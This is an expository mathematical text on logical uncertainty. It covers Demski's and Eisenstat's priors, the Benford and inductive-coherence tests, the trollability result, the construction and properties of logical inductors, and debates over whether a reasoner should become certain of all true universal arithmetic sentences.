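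Their construction, which needs no random process, starts with a list of all sentences that hold in at least one of these interpretations. For each sentence, we choose an interpretation in which it holds, and we give the ith choice weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so that the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, and so on add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen interpretations in which it holds. "All swans are white" is on the list, so it has positive probability, and by the Gaifman condition its probability tends to 1 as we observe more and more white swans.

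A true Π1 sentence of pure arithmetic holds in all the chosen interpretations, so it has probability 1 before anyone checks an instance. But a sentence of pure arithmetic is on the list exactly when it is true, so making the list requires knowing which arithmetical sentences are true. No computable sequence of guesses converges to this prior, or to any other coherent assignment over PA that satisfies the Gaifman condition.

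### From a frequency to a single case

In December 2013, participants in a MIRI workshop tried to work out what a good prior should do besides being coherent. Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes the results, which came from Paul Christiano, Hahn and others. The note imagines a mathematician who considers only a finite set S of sentences and recognises logical equivalences only if their proofs stay within S. It asks for a prior with four properties:

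- A program can compute the prior from S and quickly approximate the effect of adding an axiom.
- As S grows to include all sentences, the probabilities approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which we add them.
- A sentence of length l has probability at least 2^(−l), unless coherence forces it to be 0.
- Given that 90 per cent of the sentences φ(0), ..., φ(N) are true, each of them has probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires something else.

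Demski's process, restricted to sentences in S, has the second and third properties. Hahn thinks the process would be difficult to compute quickly, and credits Christiano with noticing that it also seems to lack the fourth property.

To see the problem, suppose the theory already contains "exactly 900,000 of the sentences φ(1), ..., φ(1,000,000) are true" and nothing else about these sentences. When one of them comes up, the process is equally likely to draw it or its negation. After it has settled about 200,000 of them, about 100,000 are false. The theory allows no more false ones, so the remaining 800,000 or so must be true. The average probability over the million sentences is 0.9, as it should be. But sentences with short numerals tend to come up early, so φ(7) has a probability of about 0.5, while many sentences with long numerals have probabilities close to 1.

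Hahn's own example has 10^100 sentences. Some hundred-digit numbers in this range have a short description, such as the last hundred digits before the decimal point in π times a huge power of 7. The sentence about such a number also has a probability of about 0.5. Under Demski's prior, easily described cases are therefore likely exceptions to a statistical pattern, even if they have nothing else in common.

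The Gaifman condition does not solve this problem. It helps a reasoner get from instances to a universal claim, from which each new instance follows logically. But "90 per cent of these sentences are true" does not imply anything about φ(7) in particular, so the prior has to connect the frequency with the individual case.

The note suggests three possible solutions but does not work any of them out. The first, proposed by Christiano, is to choose the coherent prior that maximises a weighted version of entropy, a measure of how uncertain the probabilities are. The formula in the note lacks a minus sign, so maximising it as written would favour certainty. The second is to express the evidence as "a sentence drawn from this sequence with chances given by μ is true with probability 90 per cent", which would require adding a symbol for μ to the language. The third is to draw groups of sentences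 or favour more expressive ones, so that the process could exploit regularities in a sequence. Hahn considers the second idea more promising than the third.

### Judging a predictor before its limit

A coherent limit does not determine what probability a decidable sentence should have before a proof can be found. Demski hoped that approximations to his prior would behave sensibly during that time. For example, the probability of a universal sentence whose proof is too long to find should still tend to rise as the program verifies more instances. He could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation.

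Two later proposals test a predictor on infinite sequences of sentences. Both use the probability the predictor assigns to the nth sentence before it has had enough time to prove or refute that sentence.

#### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* considers a program that gives each sentence a single probability within a time limit. Its example uses the numbers 3↑3, 3↑↑3, 3↑↑↑3 and so on, where each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. The first is 3^3 = 27, and the second is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third is an exponential tower of more than seven trillion 3s, and we will probably never know its first digit.

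All these numbers are powers of 3. The proportion of powers of 3 whose first digit is 1 tends to log10(2), or about 30.1 per cent, as Benford's law predicts. Let φ_n be the sentence "the first digit of the number with n arrows is 1". A program passes the Benford test if the probability it gives φ_n within the time limit tends to log10(2) as n grows.

A program could pass by having this number built in, so the paper also defines a generalised test. This covers every sequence of decidable sentences that a fast program can recognise and whose truth values look like independent tosses of a coin with chance p of "true". More precisely, if a fast program of length k picks out a subsequence, the fraction of true sentences among the subsequence's first m members must stay within a constant times k√(log log m)/√m of p. A predictor passes the generalised test if its probabilities tend to p on every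 such sequence. The Benford sentences plausibly form such a sequence, but this is unproven.

The paper's algorithm passes the generalised test by using reference classes. It compares a new sentence with sets of sentences that short programs pick out, and bases its probability on the frequency of true sentences among the members it has already decided. Other programs can pick out subsets in which the frequency is different, which counts as evidence against that probability. The algorithm chooses the probability for which the strongest such evidence is weakest, and it penalises complicated reference classes. The test covers only decidable sentences, so it places no requirement on the probability of a true Π1 sentence that the base theory cannot prove.

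#### Inductive coherence

The second proposal tests whether a predictor recognises logical relationships before it can prove them. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues call a sequence of sentences quickly computable if some program prints its nth sentence in a time that grows at most like a power of n. A predictor is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
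- If φ_1, φ_2, ... is quickly computable and PA proves that each φ_n implies φ_(n+1), then P_n(φ_n) converges.
- If three sequences are quickly computable and PA proves, for each n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true, then P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) tends to 1.

For example, suppose a slow program f returns 0 or 1 on some inputs and runs forever on others. Let φ_n be "f(n) = 0", let ψ_n be "f(n) = 1", and let χ_n be "f(n) returns neither". The third condition requires the probabilities of these sentences at stage n to add up to nearly 1 once n is large, even if running f(n) would take far longer than stage n allows.

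The conditions also apply to sequences that repeat one sentence forever. Every sentence implies itself, so the second condition gives each sentence a limit probability, and the other two conditions make these limits coherent.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues show that a computable approximation to the program-sampling prior is inductively coherent. At stage n, the approximation runs 2^n random programs for 2^n steps each and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2^n. Suppose a fast program prints an infinite sequence of theorems, most of which have extremely long proofs. When n is large, this program is almost certainly among the 2^n samples. Its list cannot contradict PA, so the process accepts it, along with the nth theorem, long before a proof of that theorem is available. A process that sampled individual sentences would have to draw each theorem separately.

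Because the limit is the program-sampling prior, the true Π1 sentences that PA does not prove still have limit probabilities below 1. Inductive coherence also does not guarantee that probabilities reflect frequencies. For example, it does not require a probability of 10 per cent that the 10^100th decimal digit of π is a 7, though that is a sensible answer. When Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues wrote their paper, they did not know how to combine inductive coherence with the ability to learn frequencies. In September 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues presented the logical inductor, which has a coherent limit and also learns such frequencies.

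### Trolling a Bayesian reasoner

A Bayesian reasoner could start with a computable prior and condition on theorems as they become available. The prior can respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not" while treating each quantified sentence as an unanalysed unit, so truth tables are enough to check whether sentences contradict each other. The prior cannot be coherent over PA, because no program computes a coherent assignment, but we might hope that the reasoner's probabilities approach a limit that is coherent over PA as it learns more theorems.

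In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski showed that someone who reveals only true theorems, but chooses their order, can push the reasoner's probabilities up and down without end. The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant.

Let P be a prior of this kind whose values a program can compute exactly, and suppose P gives positive probability to every sentence PA does not refute. Let x be a sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

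1. Some theorem y of PA has probability at most 1/2 conditional on x. Otherwise, the probability conditional on x would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence PA refutes, and a program could separate the two sets, which is impossible.
2. Since y is a theorem, so is "x implies y". We reveal this second theorem to the reasoner.
3. Conditioning on it eliminates the case in which x is true and y is false. The weight of x falls from P(x) to P(x and y), which is at most half of P(x), while the weight of "not x" stays the same. The odds of x, P(x)/P(not x), therefore fall by at least half.

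The new probabilities satisfy the same assumptions, so we can repeat the argument. If the probability of x starts at 1/2, ten well-chosen theorems bring it below 0.1 per cent. We can raise it again by revealing theorems of the form "not x implies y", which lower the probability of "not x". Alternating between the two can bring the probability of x arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. We can find suitable theorems by listing the theorems of PA and computing their conditional probabilities.

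Demski compares this to learning about the Banach–Tarski paradox, the theorem that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the same size. This strange consequence of the axiom of choice may make someone less confident in the axiom. In the proof, however, the consequence y is a theorem, so it is no real evidence against x. The reasoner lowers its probability for x only because it has not yet recognised that y is true.

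This affects decidable sentences too. We can make the reasoner almost certain that a theorem is false before it sees a proof of the theorem. Demski also proved that a reasoner that conditions on "PA proves z" instead of on z can be manipulated in the same way. He was more worried about reasoners misleading themselves by looking for proofs in an unfortunate order than about deliberate attacks.

One response, which Demski heard at MIRI, is that the reasoner ignores how someone selected the information. If someone shows us ten red balls from a pit, our conclusion about the other balls should depend on whether that person picked at random. Demski had not found a good way to include this in the prior.

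### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (January 2018) presents Sam Eisenstat's solution, which uses Demski's process but discards a sentence only if truth tables show that it contradicts those kept so far. This check is computable, so a program can approximate the probabilities to any accuracy. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence of kept sentences as a model of the order in which the reasoner learns things. If the reasoner learns z as its fifth theorem, it conditions on "the fifth sentence in the sequence is z", not just on z.

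The ordinary update on "x implies y" conditions on this sentence ending up in the theory. It always does if "not x" is in the theory, so learning it favours "not x". With Eisenstat's update, the reasoner fixes only the sentences drawn so far and lets the random process continue, so the next draw can still be x or "not x". As long as the theorems revealed so far do not prove or refute x by truth tables, the probability of x is at least μ(x) and at most 1 − μ(not x), whatever theorems someone chooses to reveal.

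The probabilities also converge. Let x be a sentence that the revealed theorems never settle, with μ(x) = 0.01. We choose a finite set F of sentences that includes x, such that each draw comes from F with probability at least 0.9999.

1. From any stage on, the process will probably draw x before it draws any sentence outside F. The chance that an outside sentence comes first is at most 0.0001/0.0101, which is just under 1 per cent.
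2. If x comes first, whether the process keeps it depends only on the draws from F and on which combinations of truth values for the sentences in F are still possible.
3. There are finitely many such combinations, and revealing a theorem can only rule some of them out. From some stage on, no more of them disappear.
4. After that stage, the probability of x changes by less than 1 percentage point.

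We can make the remaining variation as small as we like by making F larger, so the probability of x has a limit. Someone choosing the theorems can make the probability swing for a while, but not forever. The limit depends on which theorems the reasoner eventually learns, not on their order.

If the reasoner eventually learns every theorem of PA, the limit is Demski's prior over PA with the same μ. For any finite set F of sentences, the combinations of truth values that remain possible are eventually exactly those consistent with PA, so the two processes give the same results for the sentences in F. Con(PA) therefore ends up with the same probability as in Demski's prior, between μ(Con(PA)) and 1 − μ(not Con(PA)). The reasoner would become certain of every true Π1 sentence if it also learned all of them from its source, but no program could be such a source.

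## How a logical inductor sets its probabilities

Garrabrant and colleagues began with a condition on bets, whereas Demski and Eisenstat had derived probabilities from a random process. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had used such a condition to justify the laws of probability. In their argument, a reasoner who assigns probability P(φ) to a sentence φ will buy or sell, for P(φ) dollars, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. If the reasoner's probabilities break the laws, a bookmaker can assemble a set of bets, called a Dutch book, on which the reasoner loses money whatever happens.

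This test is too strict for logical uncertainty. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. If the reasoner gives probability 0.1 to "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", a bookmaker who has computed the digit is certain to win. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the test in two ways. The bookmaker must choose bets using an efficient program, and the reasoner fails only if the bookmaker can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

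### Markets, traders and plausible worlds

A market is a predictor whose probabilities serve as prices. On day n, traders can buy or sell shares in φ for P_n(φ) dollars each. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3, ..., each containing the one before. In the standard example, D_n consists of the theorems of PA with a proof of at most n symbols.

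A world labels every sentence "true" or "false". It is plausible on day n if its labels obey the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and it makes every sentence in D_n true. The truth tables treat a quantified sentence as a single unit, so a theorem can be false in some plausible worlds until the deductive process has produced either the theorem or sentences that imply it by truth tables alone. Worlds drop out as n grows, and those that remain plausible on every day are the complete consistent theories extending PA.

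A trading strategy for day n specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices through day n. The amounts must be continuous functions of the prices, built from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum, and 1/max(1, x), a form of division that never divides by zero. A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a power of n.

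A trader can profit without judging whether a sentence is true. For example, one strategy compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buys the cheaper one and sells an equal amount of the other, trading in proportion to the price difference. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.6, it buys a tenth of a share in φ and sells a tenth of a share in "not not φ". The two shares have the same value in every plausible world, so the strategy gains one cent whether or not φ is true.

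A trader's net value in a given world is the total value of its trades so far. Buying a share of φ on day n adds 1 − P_n(φ) if φ is true in that world and −P_n(φ) if it is false. Selling a share adds the opposite amount. We calculate the net value on each day n in every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the set of these values, across all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound.

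Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.5, and a trader buys one share a day. If the sentence first appears in the deductive process on day 20, the trader's net value after 19 days is −$9.50 in the worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2. On day 20 those worlds stop being plausible, and the net value is $10 in every remaining world. It then rises by 50 cents a day, so the trader exploits the market.

Traders can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever.

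A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the same condition. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets this resistance to exploitation as a precise version of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information.

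### The construction

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm combines all efficient traders into one and sets prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

**Listing the traders.** No program can tell in general whether another program always finishes in polynomial time, so we list all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Each pair defines a trader. To find its strategy for day n, we run the program on input n for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses it. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The list contains all efficient traders and no others.

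To cap a trader's losses, we give it a budget of b dollars and scale down any trade that could take its net value below −b in some plausible world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $10 has lost $7 in one plausible world, and its next trade would lose another $6 there. Only $3 is left, so we halve the trade. We calculate a scaling factor for every plausible world and use the smallest. If the trader's net value has already reached −b in some plausible world, the trader must stop trading. The budget doesn't affect a trader whose losses always stay below b dollars.

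We combine all the traders into a single trader. A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but we do not know the limit in advance, so we include a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. The copy of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars gets weight 2^(−k−b) and starts trading on day k. The weighted budgets add up to $2, so the combined trader can never lose more than that. If some copy exploits the market, the combined trader does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on all the others.

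The combined trader contains infinitely many copies of traders with different budgets, but a program can still compute its strategy. Only the first n traders are active on day n, and all sufficiently large budgets have the same effect, so the program can add up the weights of the copies with those budgets in one step.

The inductor must then find prices for day n at which the combined trader cannot gain. Suppose first that there is only one sentence, with price p, and that one trader buys 0.9 − p shares and another buys 0.3 − p, where a negative number means a sale. If their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, the combined trader buys 0.525 − 0.75p shares. This is zero at p = 0.7, where the first trader's weighted purchases cancel the second trader's weighted sales.

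We adjust the prices of many sentences at once with the following rule. We add to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at the current prices, or subtract the number it would sell. We then replace any result below 0 by 0 and any result above 1 by 1. This rule is continuous because the trader's strategy is. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves some point unchanged, so the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged.

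At these prices, the combined trader buys a sentence only if its price is $1 and sells it only if its price is $0. Neither trade can profit in any world. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham describes the result as probabilities at which the combined trader makes no bets. This is right, except that the trader may still make these profitless trades.

The exact prices may be irrational, but at some rational prices close to them, the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world. The algorithm finds such prices by trying finite lists of rational prices until one works. It can check each list because the strategy involves finitely many sentences, which have finitely many combinations of truth values. Sentences outside the strategy get price 0 for the day.

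Over all days, the combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market. Therefore no efficient trader exploits it, and the market is a logical inductor.

The deductive process affects these prices only through the budgets. When a proof appears, worlds in which the theorem is false stop being plausible. Traders that bought the theorem no longer have to cover a possible loss on it, so they can make larger trades and have more influence on later prices. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that this way of updating probabilities is not very transparent.

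### Continuity and self-referential sentences

Without continuity, there might be no suitable prices. For each n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence χ_n that PA proves equivalent to "P_n(χ_n) < 0.5". Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ_n if the price on day n is below 0.5, and sell one otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents at any price. If the price is below 0.5, χ_n is true and the trader has paid less than 50 cents for a share worth $1. If the price is 0.5 or more, χ_n is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for at least 50 cents.

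A continuous strategy cannot jump from buying to selling. It might buy one share at any price up to 0.49, sell one at any price of 0.51 or more, and change gradually in between, making no trade at 0.50. In effect, traders can respond to prices with only limited precision.

The price on day n of the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p" tends to p as n grows, for any rational number p strictly between 0 and 1. Take p = 0.8. If the price on day n were below 0.79 for infinitely many n, the sentences for those days would be true, and a trader could keep profiting by buying them. If it were above 0.81 for infinitely many n, those sentences would be false, and a trader could keep profiting by selling them. The price must therefore settle so close to 0.8 that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on. On later days, the deductive process works out what the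 price on day n was, and the price of that day's sentence tends to 0 or 1.

Like the reflective assignments of Christiano and his co-authors, a logical inductor is only approximately accurate about its own current prices. Take an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n. If P_n(φ_n) is between 0.6 and 0.7 and not too close to either end, then on day n the inductor gives a probability close to 1 to the sentence "P_n(φ_n) is between 0.6 and 0.7". If the price is clearly outside the interval, that probability is close to 0. As n grows, the errors tend to 0, and so can the margin around 0.6 and 0.7 within which the inductor may give an intermediate probability.

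### Every sentence has a limit probability

If the price of φ has no limit, it falls below some number infinitely often and rises above some larger number infinitely often. Suppose these numbers are 0.4 and 0.6. A trader can then buy a share whenever the price is below 0.4 and sell it when the price next exceeds 0.6, earning at least 20 cents in each completed round. At worst, φ is false while the trader holds a share, and the trader loses what it paid, which is less than 40 cents. From the third round on, past profits cover that loss.

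This strategy is not continuous, so Garrabrant and colleagues smooth it. The trader always holds between 0 and 1 share. As the price falls from 0.45 to 0.40, the trader buys a growing fraction of the amount it needs to reach a whole share. This fraction is zero at 0.45 and one at 0.40. As the price rises from 0.55 to 0.60, the trader sells a growing fraction of what it holds. The table shows an example with seven days of prices.

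| Day | Price of φ | Trade | Shares held afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | buys 1 | 1 | −$0.380 |
| 2 | 0.50 | none | 1 | −$0.380 |
| 3 | 0.62 | sells 1 | 0 | $0.240 |
| 4 | 0.43 | buys 0.4 | 0.4 | $0.068 |
| 5 | 0.39 | buys 0.6 | 1 | −$0.166 |
| 6 | 0.57 | sells 0.4 | 0.6 | $0.062 |
| 7 | 0.61 | sells 0.6 | 0 | $0.428 |

The trader never pays more than 45 cents per share and never sells for less than 55 cents, so it earns at least 10 cents each time it buys and then sells a share. Since it never holds more than one share, its net value cannot fall below −$0.45 in any world. If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, the trader's profits would grow without bound and it would exploit the market. No efficient trader exploits a logical inductor, so the price of every sentence converges to a limit.

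The cap on shares is essential. Without it, a trader could buy 10 shares before its first sale, 100 before its second and 1,000 before its third. It would make a profit each time, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not meet the definition of exploiting the market.

Like the reasoners in Demski's trolling argument, a logical inductor learns theorems one at a time. The argument does not apply to it, however, because a trader could make unlimited profits if a sentence's probability kept swinging between two fixed levels forever.

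### The limits are coherent

Since the prices settle, a trader could exploit a lasting violation of coherence every day. Suppose PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, and the limit probabilities are 0.3 for φ, 0.4 for ψ and 0.6 for "φ or ψ". Coherence requires the probability of "φ or ψ" to be 0.7, the sum of the other two.

From some day on, each of the three prices is within 0.01 of its limit, and no plausible world makes both φ and ψ true. A trader can wait for that day and then buy one share of "φ or ψ" and sell one share each of φ and ψ every day. Each day it pays at most 61 cents and receives at least 68 cents. In a world where φ or ψ is true, the share it bought is worth $1, and so is exactly one of the shares it sold. If both are false, all three are worthless. So the trader gains at least 7 cents a day in every plausible world and exploits the market. If the limit for "φ or ψ"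 were above 0.7, a trader could exploit the market by making the opposite trades.

A trader could exploit a theorem with a limit probability of 0.9 more simply. Once the theorem appeared in the deductive process, the trader could buy a share every day at about 90 cents, and each share would be worth $1 in every plausible world. A trader could likewise exploit a refuted sentence by selling shares in it if its limit were above 0.

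These traders must start on the right day. That day is a fixed number, so some program has it built in, and we don't need a general method for finding it. The criterion excludes every efficient trader that exploits the market, including those we could not identify.

A logical inductor over PA is therefore a convergent predictor with a coherent limit, so it gives some true Π1 sentences limit probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. The same is true of the predictor that approximates Demski's prior. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the main advantage of a logical inductor to be how soon its probabilities become reasonable.

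### Believing theorems before their proofs appear

Suppose an efficient program lists sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., all of which are theorems of PA. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1 as n grows. If PA instead refutes every sentence on the list, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property provability induction, and it holds however long the proofs are.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program that takes a number n as input, runs for a very long time, and always returns 0, 1 or 2. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n, the program returns 0, 1 or 2". These sentences are quick to write down, and PA proves each of them by reproducing the program's run. Suppose the run for input n is so long that the proof of φ_n appears only on day 2^n. For n = 1,000, the number of that day has more than 300 digits. Once n is large enough, the inductor is still nearly certain of φ_n by day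 n. This can happen even if PA does not prove that the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input. In that case, the inductor's probability for the universal sentence converges to a limit below 1, since Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor gives limit probability 1 only to theorems of its base theory.

To see why, suppose P_n(φ_n) were below 0.9 infinitely often. A trader could buy a share of φ_n on such a day, wait until the proof appears, and then look for the next opportunity. Each share costs less than 90 cents and ends up worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains at least 10 cents each time and never has more than 90 cents at risk. To remain efficient, it spends only a little time each day checking whether the proof has appeared. It may notice a proof long after it appears, but it always notices eventually. (The actual trader buys fractions of shares to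 keep its strategy continuous.)

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's growing trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could trust new ones that he could not prove.

The same result covers sentences much further down the list than the nth on day n. If a program can efficiently list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, and so on, another can efficiently list φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, and so on. Applying the result to the second list shows that the probability the inductor gives φ_(n²) on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

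A similar trader forces the inductor to learn frequencies. Let φ_n be "the digit of π at position A(n) is a 7", where A grows so fast that nobody can compute these digits in time. Suppose that 10 per cent of the sentences are true and that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out an infinite subsequence with a different frequency. Then P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.1. If the price were below 0.08 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on each of those days. In the long run, a tenth of those shares would pay $1, so the trader would gain at least 2 cents per share on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π satisfy the assumption.

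If the frequency of true sentences never settles, a weaker result holds for decidable sentences. The average price and the proportion of true sentences come arbitrarily close infinitely often, but they can be far apart in between. Garrabrant and colleagues consider a list with blocks of 1, 10, 100 sentences and so on. All the sentences in a block state that the same distant digit of π is even. A reasoner that cannot predict the digits should give each sentence probability 1/2, but if the tenth block is true, at least 90 per cent of the sentences up to the end of that block are true.

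### Rates of convergence and running time

None of these results gives the day by which the inductor learns a pattern, but the construction does limit how often a price can swing. The combined trader gains less than $1 in total, and all other copies together lose at most $2, so the kth trader with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. The trader that profits from swings between 0.4 and 0.6 can operate with a budget of $1 and gains at least 10 cents per round. If it is number 100 on the list, the bound allows more than 10^31 rounds and does not limit how many days each round takes.

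For a logical inductor over PA, Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can compute a rate of convergence, even for theorems alone. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and each whole number b, a day after which P_n(φ) stays above 1 − 1/b if φ is a theorem. We could then decide whether any φ is a theorem by running two searches in parallel:

- One search looks for a proof of φ.
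- The other looks for a b and a later day on which P_n(φ) is at most 1 − 1/b.

Only the first search succeeds if φ is a theorem, and only the second succeeds if φ is not, because a logical inductor gives every unprovable sentence a limit probability below 1. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of PA, which no program can do.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Every day, it tries lists of rational prices one after another and checks each against every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. One hundred sentences can have 2^100 combinations, or about 10^30. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. They compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no program can carry out but resembles practical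 methods that combine the advice of many predictors. They suggest trying simpler traders and approximate pricing methods in a restricted area of mathematics, but did not test this.

A better implementation could be faster, but no logical inductor over PA can compute its prices in polynomial time. If one could, an efficient trader could run the inductor's own program to find P_n(χ_n) in advance, where χ_n is the sentence "P_n(χ_n) < 0.5". The trader would then write a fixed instruction for day n, either "buy one share" or "sell one share", which is continuous because it does not depend on the prices. It would gain at least 50 cents on every bet and keep its risk below $1 by waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, so it would exploit the inductor.

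The same argument shows why the criterion has to limit the traders' computing power. Any computable market over PA can be exploited by some computable trader that has enough time to calculate the market's prices before it trades.

Users also cannot direct the algorithm's computation towards a particular question. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture would have to run the whole market and wait, because the algorithm cannot prioritize sentences that might prove or refute the conjecture.

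## Should a reasoner become certain of every true universal sentence?

A logical inductor over PA approaches certainty only of sentences that PA proves, so its limit probability for Con(PA) stays below 1 however many numbers someone checks without finding a proof of a contradiction. The instance-checking predictor approaches certainty of Con(PA) and every other true Π1 sentence. Whether the logical inductor's failure to do so is a fault depends on whether good reasoning requires approaching certainty of all these sentences. Mathematics can show which other requirements conflict with this requirement, but not which of them a reasoner should give up.

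### Induction from checked cases

In ordinary induction, we become more confident of a general claim as we observe more instances that fit it. Gödel saw no reason to exclude this method from mathematics. In an unpublished essay of 1951, which *Two philosophical applications of algorithmic information theory* quotes, he imagined an equation F(n) = G(n) verified up to very large values of n. He thought we could have good reasons to conjecture both that the equation always holds and that no general proof of it exists. If both conjectures were true, someone who insisted on a proof would never believe the equation, despite the good evidence for it.

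Whether induction leads to certainty depends on the prior. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that, after n successes, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to success in the next instance. The probability that the next m instances all succeed is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 99 successes, this is 1/2 for the next 100 instances and 1 per cent for the next 9,900. For infinitely many instances it is 0, however large n is.

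Haldane proposed a different rule, which gives the universal claim a positive probability. For example, we can put half of the initial probability on "every instance succeeds" and apply Laplace's assumptions to the other half. Under those assumptions, n successes in a row have probability 1/(n + 1), so after n successes the odds in favour of the universal claim are n + 1 to 1. Its probability is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same value the instance-checking predictor uses.

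This probability tends to 1 because, under the prior, a false claim must eventually fail on some instance we check. If we also give some probability to the claim being false even though every instance we could ever check succeeds, the probability of the claim tends to a value below 1. This added possibility corresponds to non-standard models of PA.

### Conjectures with heavy numerical support

*Confirming Mathematical Conjectures by Analogy* (2022) notes that mathematicians often treat a vast number of positive instances as real support for a conjecture. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) gives the four colour theorem as a case where people found only positive instances before proving it. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) repeats James Franklin's question of how some professors manage to pick plausible unproven conjectures for their doctoral students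 if such methods are unreliable.

The method also has well-known failures. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 on, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repetitions. He had checked this up to 1,500, but it fails at 906,150,257. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, discusses a more extreme case. A standard estimate of the number of primes up to x was too high in every case mathematicians had checked, yet J. E. Littlewood proved that it is sometimes too low. The first x for which it is too low is at most about 1.4 × 10^316.

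In 2007, the philosopher Alan Baker argued that checked instances give no support to a claim about all numbers, because we can only check small numbers and a number's size affects its properties. He withdrew this conclusion in 2024 in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*. He still regards small numbers as an unrepresentative sample, but now thinks they provide a more severe test because unusual combinations of properties are concentrated among them. For example, the only numbers that are both squares and Fibonacci numbers are 0, 1 and 144. He compares this to testing a supposed limit of human endurance on professional athletes. He claims only that the instances give some support, not knowledge or compelling grounds for belief.

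Support that keeps growing need not approach certainty. Paseau supposes that each new instance increases the strength of the evidence, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The values then have a limit, which may be 1 or less. He derives a limit of 1 only by also assuming that the probability of the universal claim is the infinite product of the probabilities of its instances. In his numerical example, the claim starts with a probability of about 0.707. By the same formula, the probability reaches 0.96 after two successful checks and exceeds 0.998 after five.

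This assumption amounts to the Gaifman condition, since the infinite product is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of instances. If we keep the probabilities of the instances but start the universal claim at 0.6, its probability tends to 0.6/0.707, or about 0.85.

Mathematicians also rarely rely on counting confirmed cases alone. Computers have confirmed Goldbach's conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, and larger even numbers tend to be sums of two primes in more ways. By a rough estimate from the density of primes, a typical even number up to that limit is a sum of two primes in more than 500 trillion ways. Paseau concludes that the first counterexample, if there is one, is probably small.

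The practice therefore supports high probabilities for some familiar conjectures. A requirement covering every true Π1 sentence goes much further, because it includes sentences about the predictor's own future values, for which nobody has comparable evidence. A convergent predictor can be certain of any listable set of true Π1 sentences, so it can be certain of every conjecture mathematicians have good reason to trust, provided those conjectures are true.

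### Universal sentences with provable instances

In an online discussion, one participant guessed, without having an argument, that if each instance of "for all n, φ(n)" is provable, the probability of the universal sentence should approach 1 even if that sentence has no proof. Another replied that, by Sawin's theorem, a convergent predictor that behaved this way would disbelieve some true Π2 sentence.

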